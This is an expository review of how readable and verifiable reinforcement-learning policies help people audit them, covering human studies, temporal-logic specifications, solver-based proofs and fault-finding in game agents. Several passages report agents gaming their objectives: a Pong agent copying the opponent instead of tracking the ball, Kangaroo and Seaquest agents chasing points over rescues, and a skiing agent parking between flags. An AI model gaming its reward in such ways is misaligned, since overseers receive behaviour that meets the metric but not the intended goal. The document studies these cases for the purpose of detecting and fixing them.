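People who can predict a model's output might still fail to notice when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a linear regression to help estimate New York apartment prices. The regression adds up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. It used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

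In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, and people who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst. Showing people the formula therefore helped only when it had few features.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. A careful person should have corrected the price downwards, but people who saw the formula corrected it less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

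In the third experiment, people who saw the formula did not do worse. Participants in that experiment estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look at each apartment more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse than the others when they were not warned, but did about as well when they were.

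This is good evidence that predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are different skills. But the participants were estimating prices and hadn't been asked to look for faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A readable model can therefore help someone looking for its weaknesses, even if it distracts someone using it to make a decision.

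### From plans to Boolean policies

None of these experiments tested a Boolean-structured policy, and the differences affect how far the results apply.

A specification permits many plans, but a policy without randomness gives one action in each state. If nothing else in the environment moves, the policy produces a single route from any given start, and a reader can trace it step by step. The difficulty in the guard example was that a reader could overlook a second, dangerous route, and here there is no second route. On a single map, a small policy may therefore be easier to validate than a specification.

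That advantage shrinks when the policy has to work from many starting points or around other moving objects, because each combination can lead to a different route. A specification such as "never go above row 2" also describes the robot's positions directly. A policy gives only the next move, which is why the one-line rule for following another car could look safe and still cause a crash.

Rule sets and trees over the current state contain no time operators, and the policy applies its rules again at every step. People therefore cannot misread an "until" or forget an "always", which removes the misconceptions that Greenman and colleagues found.

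The choice of predicates probably made the second experiment harder than some audits would be. Hurley and colleagues wrote all their conditions in terms of fixed columns and rows because, they explain, a condition such as "always more than 2 squares from a red player" would have made the task trivial. The lava policy's predicates, such as "lava ahead", also refer directly to the hazard. A policy that tests raw coordinates is more like the specifications in the experiment, and will probably be harder to check than the lava policy even if it has the same number of rules.

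Most participants were also beginners who had at most about an hour to learn an invented game. A professional auditor would know the system and could spend days on it. People familiar with formal methods did only modestly better, which suggests that knowing the notation isn't enough, but neither experiment recruited people whose job is to find loopholes.

Nobody in either capture-the-flag experiment tried to validate a neural network, so the results can't show that logical rules are no easier to validate than a network. People given thousands of weights might have done no better than guessing. The results do cast doubt on the stronger claim that people can establish that a system is safe by reading its logic. If people make this many mistakes with short rules about a small grid, a developer who makes that claim about a larger policy needs to test it with people.

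Even when software does the searching, a person has to decide whether it checks the right properties. Hurley and colleagues cite the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in implementing them.

### Remedies and the tests of them so far

Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable to people, but that they shouldn't abandon formal specifications as a way to explain behaviour. The 2023 paper proposes that people choose the right specification from several instead of approving or rejecting one, see example runs next to the rules, and work with rules rewritten in equivalent forms that suit human readers. It also suggests that people may need training in finding ways to break rules, as auditors and lawyers do.

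Choosing among specifications should make people less tempted to approve whatever they are shown. Later researchers have developed ways to let people choose without comparing formulas. *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing* (2025) starts from the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues, which is ambiguous because it doesn't define a colleague. A language model turned the requirement into several formal versions. Software then found three example situations that together distinguish six candidate versions, so a person only has to say whether each situation is acceptable. Three is the minimum, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four candidates.

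Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply a similar idea to behaviour over time. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It repeatedly picks two of them, finds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and has the user judge whether that sequence is acceptable. For a delivery robot, the sequence might be a run in which the robot picks up two objects before delivering one.

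When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found the right formula in all 36 test cases. Beyond ten initial examples, it needed fewer than seven questions on average, even though it sometimes started with millions of candidates. But the answers came from a simulated user. A real user may answer wrongly, and because the program discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, one mistake could eliminate the right one. Each question does concern only a single run, though, and judging one run is easier than judging whether a whole specification is safe.

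Example runs might also help if software chose revealing ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that only just obey the rules. With STL, software can find these runs by calculating how far each one is from breaking a formula. In the guard example, a route that touches row 2 has no margin under the condition y ≤ 2, so a program searching for narrow margins would show a route that may pass right next to the guard. This works less well when the dangerous behaviour obeys the rules by a wide margin.

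*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested a system that shows people example runs. Users choose from menus to describe a situation, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the description into temporal logic and plays recorded clips that match. In a first study, 40 members of the public answered six questions that required matching descriptions to clips or text. On four of the questions, about 90% of answers were correct. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" and from misunderstanding conditions on what happens during a clip.

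In a second study, 13 graduate students had to find out what made a simulated car switch from driving normally to trying to crash. The trigger was being in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Eight students could search for clips, while the other five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

| | Could search for clips | Watched selected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
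| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but being able to search for specific situations seems to help people test a suspicion. Four of the five people with selected clips had the right idea at the start, and three of them abandoned it because they couldn't call up the clips that would have confirmed it.

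The car's policy was a neural network, and the students never read any rules, so the study doesn't show whether examples make logical rules easier to validate. It shows that people can investigate a policy they can't read, so clip search would be a natural method to compare with readable rules in future experiments. The researchers had also told the students that the car was faulty and what it did wrong, an advantage auditors usually lack.

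## Proving safety properties with a solver

A person reading a set of rules can overlook one dangerous case among many safe ones, but a program can cover every case. A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that there are none. To learn whether a policy ever takes action X in a region R, an auditor writes a formula that is true exactly when the state lies in R and the policy takes X. If the solver finds values, they describe a state in R where the policy takes X. If it proves that there are none, the policy never takes X in R, and this holds even if no one can read the policy.

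### Two queries on the lava policy

The lava policy turns if L ∨ (W ∧ E) and otherwise goes forward. Most solvers accept only an AND of ORs, and each OR is a *clause*. To write the policy in this form, the auditor gives the output of each gate a name. Let A stand for W ∧ E, and let T stand for "the agent turns". Seven clauses are enough:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬A ∨ W | A requires a wall ahead |
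| ¬A ∨ E | A requires an empty left square |
| A ∨ ¬W ∨ ¬E | A wall ahead and an empty left square make A true |
| T ∨ ¬L | The agent turns if lava is ahead |
| T ∨ ¬A | The agent turns if A is true |
| ¬T ∨ L ∨ A | The agent turns only for one of these two reasons |
| ¬L ∨ ¬W | Lava and a wall are never both ahead |

To check whether the agent ever goes forward with lava ahead, the auditor adds two more clauses, L (lava is ahead) and ¬T (the agent goes forward). These make T false and L true, so the clause T ∨ ¬L is false. No values can satisfy the formula, so the agent never does this.

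To check whether the agent ever goes forward with a wall ahead, the auditor now adds W and ¬T. Because T is false, the fourth and fifth clauses force L and A to be false. Because A is false and W is true, the third clause forces E to be false. All the clauses then hold, and the solver returns a state with no lava ahead, a wall ahead, and the left square not empty. This is the row of the truth table in which the agent walks into the wall. Someone reading the policy would have had to think of this state, but an auditor using the solver only has to ask about walls.

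The last clause in the table describes the grid, not the policy, and it can change the solver's answer. Suppose the auditor asks whether the agent ever turns with a wall ahead and the left square blocked. The correct answer is no, but without the last clause the solver returns a state with both lava and a wall ahead, which cannot occur. Leaving out a fact about the environment can therefore cause false alarms. Adding an assumption that is sometimes false is worse, because it can hide a real fault.

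### Gates, thresholds and sums

A program can translate any circuit in the same way. An AND or OR gate with two inputs takes three clauses, and an exclusive-or gate takes four. A lookup table with six inputs takes at most 64, one for each entry. The tables in Kresse and Lampert's standard robot controller would therefore take at most about 131,000 clauses. The formula grows in proportion to the circuit, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster.

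Thresholds need extra clauses because some combinations of threshold bits are impossible. For each pair of neighbouring thresholds, the formula must include a rule such as "if the speed is at least 3, it is at least 2". These clauses are short, but each threshold also adds a variable for the solver to set.

Sums take more clauses to encode. A logic-gate network computes its answer by counting ones, and no single gate can compare two counts. One solution is a *sorting network*, a circuit that moves all the ones in a group to the front, so that 01011 becomes 11100. The third sorted bit is then 1 exactly when the group has at least three ones, and the formula can compare two groups bit by bit. The sorting network is made of many AND and OR gates, each with its own clauses.

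### Checking every pair of inputs

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this encoding to networks that make predictions about people, such as whether they are good credit risks. These networks are classifiers, not policies, and the paper leaves controllers to future work.

One property was fairness. If two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity, the network should give both the same answer, at least when it is confident:

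if x and x′ differ only in the sensitive attribute, and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here conf(x) is the share of the ones in the output that belong to the winning answer, and κ is a threshold. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and the solver searches for two people who get different answers. The result answers the audit question "does it use feature F?" for confident predictions. The other property, robustness, requires the same answer for two people whose numerical features differ slightly.

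The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and the researchers trained them on five datasets. For each network, they searched for the lowest κ at which the property held. With a limit of eight hours per search, they got fairness results for every network on the other four datasets and for the German Credit networks with up to 100 gates per layer. They got a result for only one of the larger German Credit networks. German Credit has 16 features, more than any of the other datasets.

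Enlarging the output layer made solving much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers made little difference. Solving could therefore be slow for robot controllers that count the ones from about 1,024 output tables, but how slow can only be known by testing.

A proof can also be correct but useless if no input meets its condition. On an income dataset, Kresse and colleagues allowed numerical features to differ by four or five thresholds and found a confidence κ above which the network was robust. But no possible input reached that confidence, so the guarantee never applied. They discovered this by using the solver to search for an input that did reach it. An auditor should request the same check with any proof of the form "if A, then B".

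### Why trees are easier than circuits

Complexity theory can show which kinds of policy are easier to check. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

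| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the action? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How few inputs must change to change the action? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the action? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| How many states with these facts lead to the action? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

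The question in the first row, whether "lava ahead" guarantees a turn, is equivalent to the safety query of whether the agent ever goes forward with lava ahead.

A program can answer this quickly for a tree because it only has to visit each leaf with action X and check whether the conditions on the path to that leaf contradict R. If at least one path doesn't contradict R, the policy does X in some state in R; otherwise, it never does X in R. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so the program needs at most 385 checks.

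A circuit has no such list of cases. Each gate can combine signals that depend on the same inputs, so the program can't examine the gates one at a time. Deciding whether a circuit can ever output a one is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove some of their results about neural networks by showing that a program can quickly turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent neural network, so a fast method for networks would also work for circuits. A logic-gate network is a Boolean circuit, so its worst case is just as hard.

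Rule sets are hard too, which is more surprising. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* considers nine kinds of query and, as the 2021 paper proves, all nine are NP-hard for rule sets in disjunctive normal form and for decision lists, but tractable for decision trees. The difficulty comes from the action that the rules leave to "otherwise". To find a state in R where the lava policy turns, it is enough to find one rule that can fire there. To find a state where it goes forward, the program has to break every rule at once:

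FORWARD = ¬L ∧ (¬W ∨ ¬E)

This formula is an AND of ORs, the form a SAT solver takes as input. With two rules the answer is obvious, but with hundreds, stopping one from firing may make another fire.

The tree is therefore easy to check because of its restricted shape, not because it uses Boolean logic. A weighted sum uses no Boolean logic, yet checking it is just as fast on the first question. The restricted shape can also make a tree much larger than an equivalent circuit. A policy that turns when an odd number of ten predicates are true takes nine gates as a circuit but 1,024 leaves as a tree, so checking the tree may take longer even though the method for checking trees is faster for a given size.

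These are worst cases, and most of the gate networks that Kresse, Yu and colleagues tested were solvable in practice. Barceló and colleagues warn that interpretability depends on people and that computational complexity is not the definitive notion of it.

### Trees against neural network verifiers

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify a decision tree and a neural network that both play Atari Pong. For each of five random game states, they calculated how far the state could change before their 769-node tree chose a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state. They then did the same for the neural network using Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time. Four of the states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. A larger tree, with 7,967 nodes, played as well as the smaller one but took 36 to 40 seconds per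 state.

The tree does better in this comparison, but it's hard to say by how much because, as Kohler and colleagues object, the times also depend on the two programs.

Network verifiers have also improved greatly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, although networks with a few million remain a challenge. Developers compare their tools in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every tool on the same hardware with standard file formats (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP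 2026)*).

Many controllers are tiny by these standards. The floating-point networks that Kresse and Lampert used for comparison have one hidden layer of 256 neurons. "Neural networks can't be verified" is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer a Boolean policy. But the million-neuron record is for a narrow property, usually that small changes to one given input don't change the answer. Checking a property over a large region of states, or over every pair of inputs, can be much harder even on a much smaller network.

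Boolean circuits keep one clear advantage because the proof covers what the chip actually computes. Network verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Such errors can add up and invalidate a safety proof. Programs that check the code itself could solve this problem, but the eight that Manino and colleagues tried on 912 examples gave the correct verdict for 11% on average and a wrong one for 3%.

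A circuit of gates does no rounding, so its logical formula matches it exactly. The same is true of a tree that only compares inputs with thresholds, but not of a tree that computes a numeric formula in each leaf. For both circuits and trees, the auditor still has to check the step that turns sensor readings into predicates.

### From one decision to the closed loop

All these queries concern a single decision. To prove that a car never crashes, the auditor has to add a model of the environment. The earlier one-line rule for following another car works as an example. Let g be the gap in metres and c the closing speed in metres per second. If the car in front keeps a constant speed, each second changes them to

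c′ = c − 2 if g < 20, otherwise c + 2

g′ = g − c′

*Bounded unrolling* makes one copy of g and c for each second and links each copy to the next with these equations. An SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic, then checks whether the resulting formula allows the gap to reach zero. Suppose the cars start at the same speed with a gap of 20 to 40 metres. For six seconds, the formula has no solution, so the car can't crash in that time. That proof doesn't cover the seventh second, and for seven seconds the formula has exactly two solutions, with starting gaps of 32 and 40 metres. Seven-second test drives from 30, 35 and 39 metres would all have ended without a crash.

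With an *invariant*, we can prove safety for any length of time. An invariant is a set of states that contains no crash, where every state leads to another state in the set. A car that starts 26 metres behind cycles through 12 states, none of them a crash. Those 12 states are an invariant, so the car will never crash from that starting point.

Both proofs assume that the car in front never brakes. Suppose the car behind is at the point in the same cycle where the gap is 14 metres and the closing speed is 6 metres per second. If the car in front suddenly slows by 4 metres per second, the car behind hits it two seconds later.

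#### Proofs about tree policies

Bastani and colleagues proved closed-loop properties for a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Their decision tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in 50 test games. They used the SMT solver Z3 to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. They did not need to unroll a whole game, because the same proof applies again after each return.

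Z3 found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this case and found that they could fix it by either adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that the policy never loses with either change, and each check took less than five seconds.

The results for balancing a pole on a cart were weaker. A tree with a single question kept the pole up in every test, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that it is safe for the first ten steps only. The proof also assumes a linear approximation of the laws of motion, which is good only while the pole is nearly upright.

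They also tried to prove *stability*, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. Both the tree and its neural teacher had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to extract a new tree from a different teacher, and they proved this tree stable in 3.9 seconds, again for an approximation of the real motion. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game, so they could prove robustness but not that the policy never loses.

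#### Proofs about circuit controllers

In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, verified closed loops with the lookup-table circuits that Kresse and Lampert had introduced. Their method, ReachECO, doesn't turn the circuit into clauses. It relies on the thresholds, which divide the states into a finite number of cells. Within a cell, the circuit always takes the same action. The method works as follows:

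1. Cover all the possible starting states with boxes, each inside a single cell.
2. Run the circuit once for each box to get its action.
3. Calculate a larger box that is certain to contain every state the system could reach by the next decision, and another for the states it passes through on the way.
4. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, stop, because the proof has failed.
5. Split the new boxes along the cell boundaries and repeat from step 2.
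6. If the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones, the system can't reach anything new, and the proof holds for ever.

When a proof fails, ReachECO searches for different actions in a few cells and tries again. The results were:

| Task | Outcome | Time, including repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car at constant speed, five controllers | All certified for unlimited time after repairs | About 19 seconds each |
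| Docking a spacecraft, three controllers | All certified until docked, one without any change | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering a car past two obstacles, one controller | Certified after changes to 39 cells | 42 seconds |

The third controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether this was a real but rare failure or a false alarm. The boxes are always slightly too large, so they can touch an obstacle that the car would miss. A proof by this method is reliable, but a failed proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

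Oversized boxes are also why many such proofs cover only a limited time. *Vancomycert*, a 2026 case study on drug delivery, reports that errors build up from step to step in tools for neural networks, so it uses invariants instead. ReachECO's proofs extend beyond a limited time only when the boxes stop spreading, as they did in the car-following task.

In that task, the researchers also gave two other methods the exact set of states in which a crash is unavoidable. With each method, they verified a controller, retrained it on its failures and repeated both steps until it passed. This took 25 seconds on average for the circuits and 1,760 seconds for ordinary neural networks. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the times include retraining and come from different verifiers.

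Much of this advantage probably comes from the circuits' thresholds. Earlier researchers used the same kind of analysis on neural networks that also take one action per cell. An engineer could therefore get a similar benefit by feeding thresholded inputs to an ordinary network.

All of this work deals with systems much smaller than the simulated humanoid. Placing 63 thresholds on each of the humanoid's 376 inputs creates 64³⁷⁶ cells, a number with 680 digits. The method visits only the cells that the system might reach, but the car-following task has just two quantities to track. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues call scaling to systems with more dimensions the most important challenge ahead.

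### Is a verifiable policy an interpretable one?

Some researchers treat ease of verification and readability as nearly the same. Barceló and colleagues define one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about it more easily, and Kohler and colleagues compared verification time with their own proxies for readability. This view has some merit, because an auditor who can quickly get answers to any question about a policy will learn a lot about it. In the Pong example, the researchers had one specific counterexample to examine, and the tree was small enough for them to find the branch that caused it.

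But a computer can check policies that people can't read. ReachECO certified circuits that nobody could trace by hand, and the 769-node tree is too large for a person to follow. When a solver proves that a car never accelerates towards a pedestrian, the auditor doesn't learn why this is true or what else the car might do. Verification is better understood as a substitute for reading the policy, and it covers only the properties that someone thought to check.

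Kohler and colleagues call designing queries that cover all the risks an open problem. For a lunar lander, one query they suggest is whether the policy ever pushes the craft towards the ground when it is already low. People also have to state each property correctly, and in the experiments with temporal logic they often misjudged what a formula allows.

For verification, understanding a policy's inputs matters more than following its logic. An auditor can write "lava ahead and FORWARD" because the policy has an input for lava, even if its rules are unreadable. If the inputs are invented predicates such as a_5 and a_8, or raw camera pixels, nobody can write the dangerous region as a formula, so a solver has nothing useful to check.

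An auditor who receives a proof should ask for the property in plain words as well as symbols, the facts it assumes about the environment, and an example state to which it applies. It also helps to put a known fault into a copy of the policy and run the solver again. If the solver still proves the property, the property doesn't cover that fault.

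## Finding and repairing faults by reading the policy

A solver checks only the properties that someone has written down, but a person reading the policy might notice a fault that nobody thought to check for. Cases where this happened would be the most direct evidence that readable policies help people find faults. The best-documented cases come from simple games.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents for nine Atari games out of steps that people can inspect. Software first lists the objects on the screen with their positions. Fixed functions then calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from this information, and VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

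In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent. The tree played well, winning by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21. But when the researchers traced the path behind one of its decisions, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can play well by copying the opponent's movements.

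To confirm the fault, the researchers changed the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but still played, and the agent did no better than one that moved at random. Ordinary neural networks trained on screen images failed just as badly. In another version, the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

The researchers repaired the agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and training it again. The new agent could play against the invisible opponent, and it won normal games by 17.5 points. They had also removed other inputs that they considered unimportant, such as colours, so comparing the two agents' scores doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. But the scores in normal games were almost the same with and without the fault, so they were no help in finding it.

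### A tree that followed the wall

In the SYMPOL case, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree solved this grid consistently, with an average return of 0.939.

The tree tests what is in particular squares near the agent. From these tests, the researchers saw that the agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal. Following the wall happens to lead to the top right corner.

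When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did the neural networks they tested. The researchers then trained a new tree on grids with random layouts. It learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, and it solved the changed grids.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes the same case, so the two texts count as one piece of evidence. In their 2025 list of uses for interpretable policies, Kohler and colleagues cited only the Pong and SYMPOL papers for detecting misaligned goals.

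### Who found the faults, and what else would have found them

Some faults in a policy come from its reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stay on the bottom floor and fight. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but agents learn to shoot enemies because the game rewards that instead.

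| Fault | Who found it | Known beforehand? | Did attribution reveal it? | Would a test of the neural policy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the opponent's paddle in Pong | The agent's developers | No, according to them | Not clearly | Yes, by hiding the opponent |
| Follows the wall instead of seeking the goal | The agent's developers | The grid was designed to test for this kind of fault | Not tested | Yes, by moving the goal |
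| Ignores the joey or the divers | The agents' developers | Predictable from the reward | Yes, the goals were not among the most important features | Yes, by watching a game |

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each input influenced a decision. For the Pong networks, Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that mattered most. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as you would expect for a good player. The opponent's paddle was a clue, but the maps didn't show how the network used it. The tree was more informative because it showed the comparison between the paddles.

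A simple test would have revealed each fault without a readable policy, but someone has to think of the test. In Pong, reading the tree gave the researchers a reason to hide the opponent, and the same test also exposed a fault in networks they couldn't read. Of these cases, Pong provides the best evidence that reading a policy helps people find faults.

The SYMPOL case is weaker evidence because the grid's designers had already thought of moving the goal. Researchers have also found similar faults in neural networks by testing alone. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

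Auditors can look for such faults systematically with *metamorphic testing*, one of the methods in *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies. The tester only needs to know how the actions in two related states should compare, not which action is right in either state. For Pong, a tester could require that the agent's paddle moves the same way if only the opponent's position changes. An agent that copies the opponent would fail this test. A skilled player might fail it too, because aiming away from the opponent is good play, so a person still has to examine the failures. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a policy is correct.

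In all these cases, the people who found the fault had built the agent. They knew the game and the meaning of every input, and they had an interest in showing that their method was useful. None of the papers reports how many trees the researchers read without noticing a fault, so we can't tell from these cases how often reading works.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 19 outside machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, including on whether they could check that the agent acts for the right reasons. The tree programs got the best ratings. But the researchers told participants "You do not have to carefully read them" and didn't ask anyone to look for a fault. They already knew about the problem with the opponent's paddle and could have asked participants to find it.

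An agricultural expert also reviewed a program that decides when to fertilise maize and confirmed that the features it relied on made sense. The program exactly reproduced a human expert's rule and had no known fault, so this doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed one.

### Changing a line of the program

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distil neural networks into trees and print them as Python programs, which people can edit. Each condition in a program tests one input or the difference between two, such as the height of the player's paddle minus the height of the ball. On six of eight Atari games, programs with 64 nodes matched or outperformed the networks they were distilled from. The programs failed to control two simulated walking robots, so repairing a policy by editing its program is limited to tasks that a small program can do.

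One of the six tests in their Pong program moves the paddle one way if the opponent's height is at most 0.25 and the other way otherwise. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height and changed nothing else. The edited program played normal Pong as well as before, because the two heights are nearly always the same in normal play, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stood still. This repair took one substitution, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their agent.

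For Seaquest, researchers added one rule at the top of a 32-node program: if the first diver's horizontal position is above zero, the submarine goes up. The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

The new rule comes before all the others, so while its condition holds, the submarine only moves up, even if an older rule would have made it dodge a shark or shoot. Someone auditing this change should also check how long the submarine survives and how many divers it saves per game, because a measure chosen to show that a fault is gone will usually miss any new fault the repair creates.

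### Putting edited rules back into a network

Baugh and colleagues edit a policy as logic and then turn it back into a neural network. They started with an agent that had learned to open three doors in a corridor and walk to a goal, then changed what it had to do at the end. In one version, it had to stop in front of the goal and use its "toggle" action, which normally opens doors. In the other, it had to stand on the goal and toggle.

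They rewrote the rules by hand for each version. One of the new rules is "toggle if a_1 and a_12 are true and a_3 is false". Software adds this rule to the network by creating an AND node with weights of 6 each for a_1 and a_12, −6 for a_3, and 0 for every other predicate. The formula used in training sets β to −12, so the node is true only if all three conditions hold. An OR node then combines this rule with the other rule for toggling. The encoder that produces the predicates stays the same.

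Both edited policies finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary neural network trained on the original corridor failed in both versions. That comparison favours the rules, because the researchers edited the rule-based policy to suit the new task but gave the network no information about it. The rule-based policy's network form is useful mainly for speed. When games were run one at a time, it took about a seventh as long per episode as the logic program.

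This example shows that people can adapt a policy to a new task by editing its rules, which isn't the same as finding and repairing a fault. The researchers knew exactly what had changed and what a_1, a_3 and a_12 stood for.

### Rules as guardrails

Engineers can also leave a neural policy unchanged and add a few rules that override it. With the rule "if lava is ahead, turn", for example, software checks each action the network selects and replaces any step into lava with a turn. An auditor who doesn't understand the network can then still be sure that the agent never steps into lava, provided that the lava sensor works.

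The rules can come from the network itself. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) presents a method called LEGIBLE, which works in three steps:

1. Learn rules that describe part of what the network does, favouring accuracy over coverage.
2. Extend the rules to related situations, using relations that a person supplies.
3. Make the network obey the extended rules while it runs, and keep the sets of rules that improve its behaviour.

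Suppose an agent reliably turns left when lava is ahead and to its right. A person who knows the task is symmetrical can supply the mirrored rule, which is to turn right when lava is ahead and to the left. If the agent earns more reward when it has to follow the mirrored rule, the network was probably handling those situations badly. The method can thus reveal a weakness that nobody noticed by reading the policy.

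A guardrail can keep an agent from reaching its goal even if every correction it makes is right. For example, an agent might face east towards lava, with the goal on the other side. The network outputs "forward", so the guardrail makes the agent turn left. The agent now faces north, where the floor is clear, and the network turns it back towards the goal. It faces the lava again, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. A solver would correctly report that the agent never enters the lava, but the agent also never reaches the goal.

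Changing the reward can backfire in the same way. Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent in a skiing game to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

An auditor can find exactly where an edit to a Boolean policy takes effect by having a solver search for states in which the old and new policies choose different actions. An edit near the top of a tree can affect many more states than one near the bottom. But the solver compares only single actions, so the auditor should also run both policies from some of those states to the end of the episode.

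### When other people edit the policy

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether people outside the research team could improve a policy by editing it. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups, with a computer-controlled partner. The researchers divided them into five groups of ten:

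| Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The participant saw the tree and could edit it |
| Decision tree | The tree retrained for up to five minutes, then the participant saw it |
| Decision tree | The participant saw the tree but couldn't change it |
| Decision tree | The participant didn't see the tree |
| Neural network | The participant saw nothing about the network |

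Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass each other ingredients and dishes. In the second, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more, which rewarded cooperation.

In the first kitchen, people with the neural network scored significantly higher than any group with a tree, but several people who edited their tree beat the neural network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds. In the second kitchen, the network group again did better than the groups that couldn't edit their trees, but its lead over the editing group was not significant. People who could edit their tree did better there than people who could only look at theirs.

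Seeing the tree brought a measurable benefit only when people could also change it. This fits the earlier Minecraft experiment, in which experts built more slowly when they had explanations.

The network's lead is weak evidence about readability, because the network was better at the cooking task from the start. With simulated partners, it had scored 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. A simple cooperative strategy that the researchers wrote by hand beat both in the second kitchen, scoring 408.

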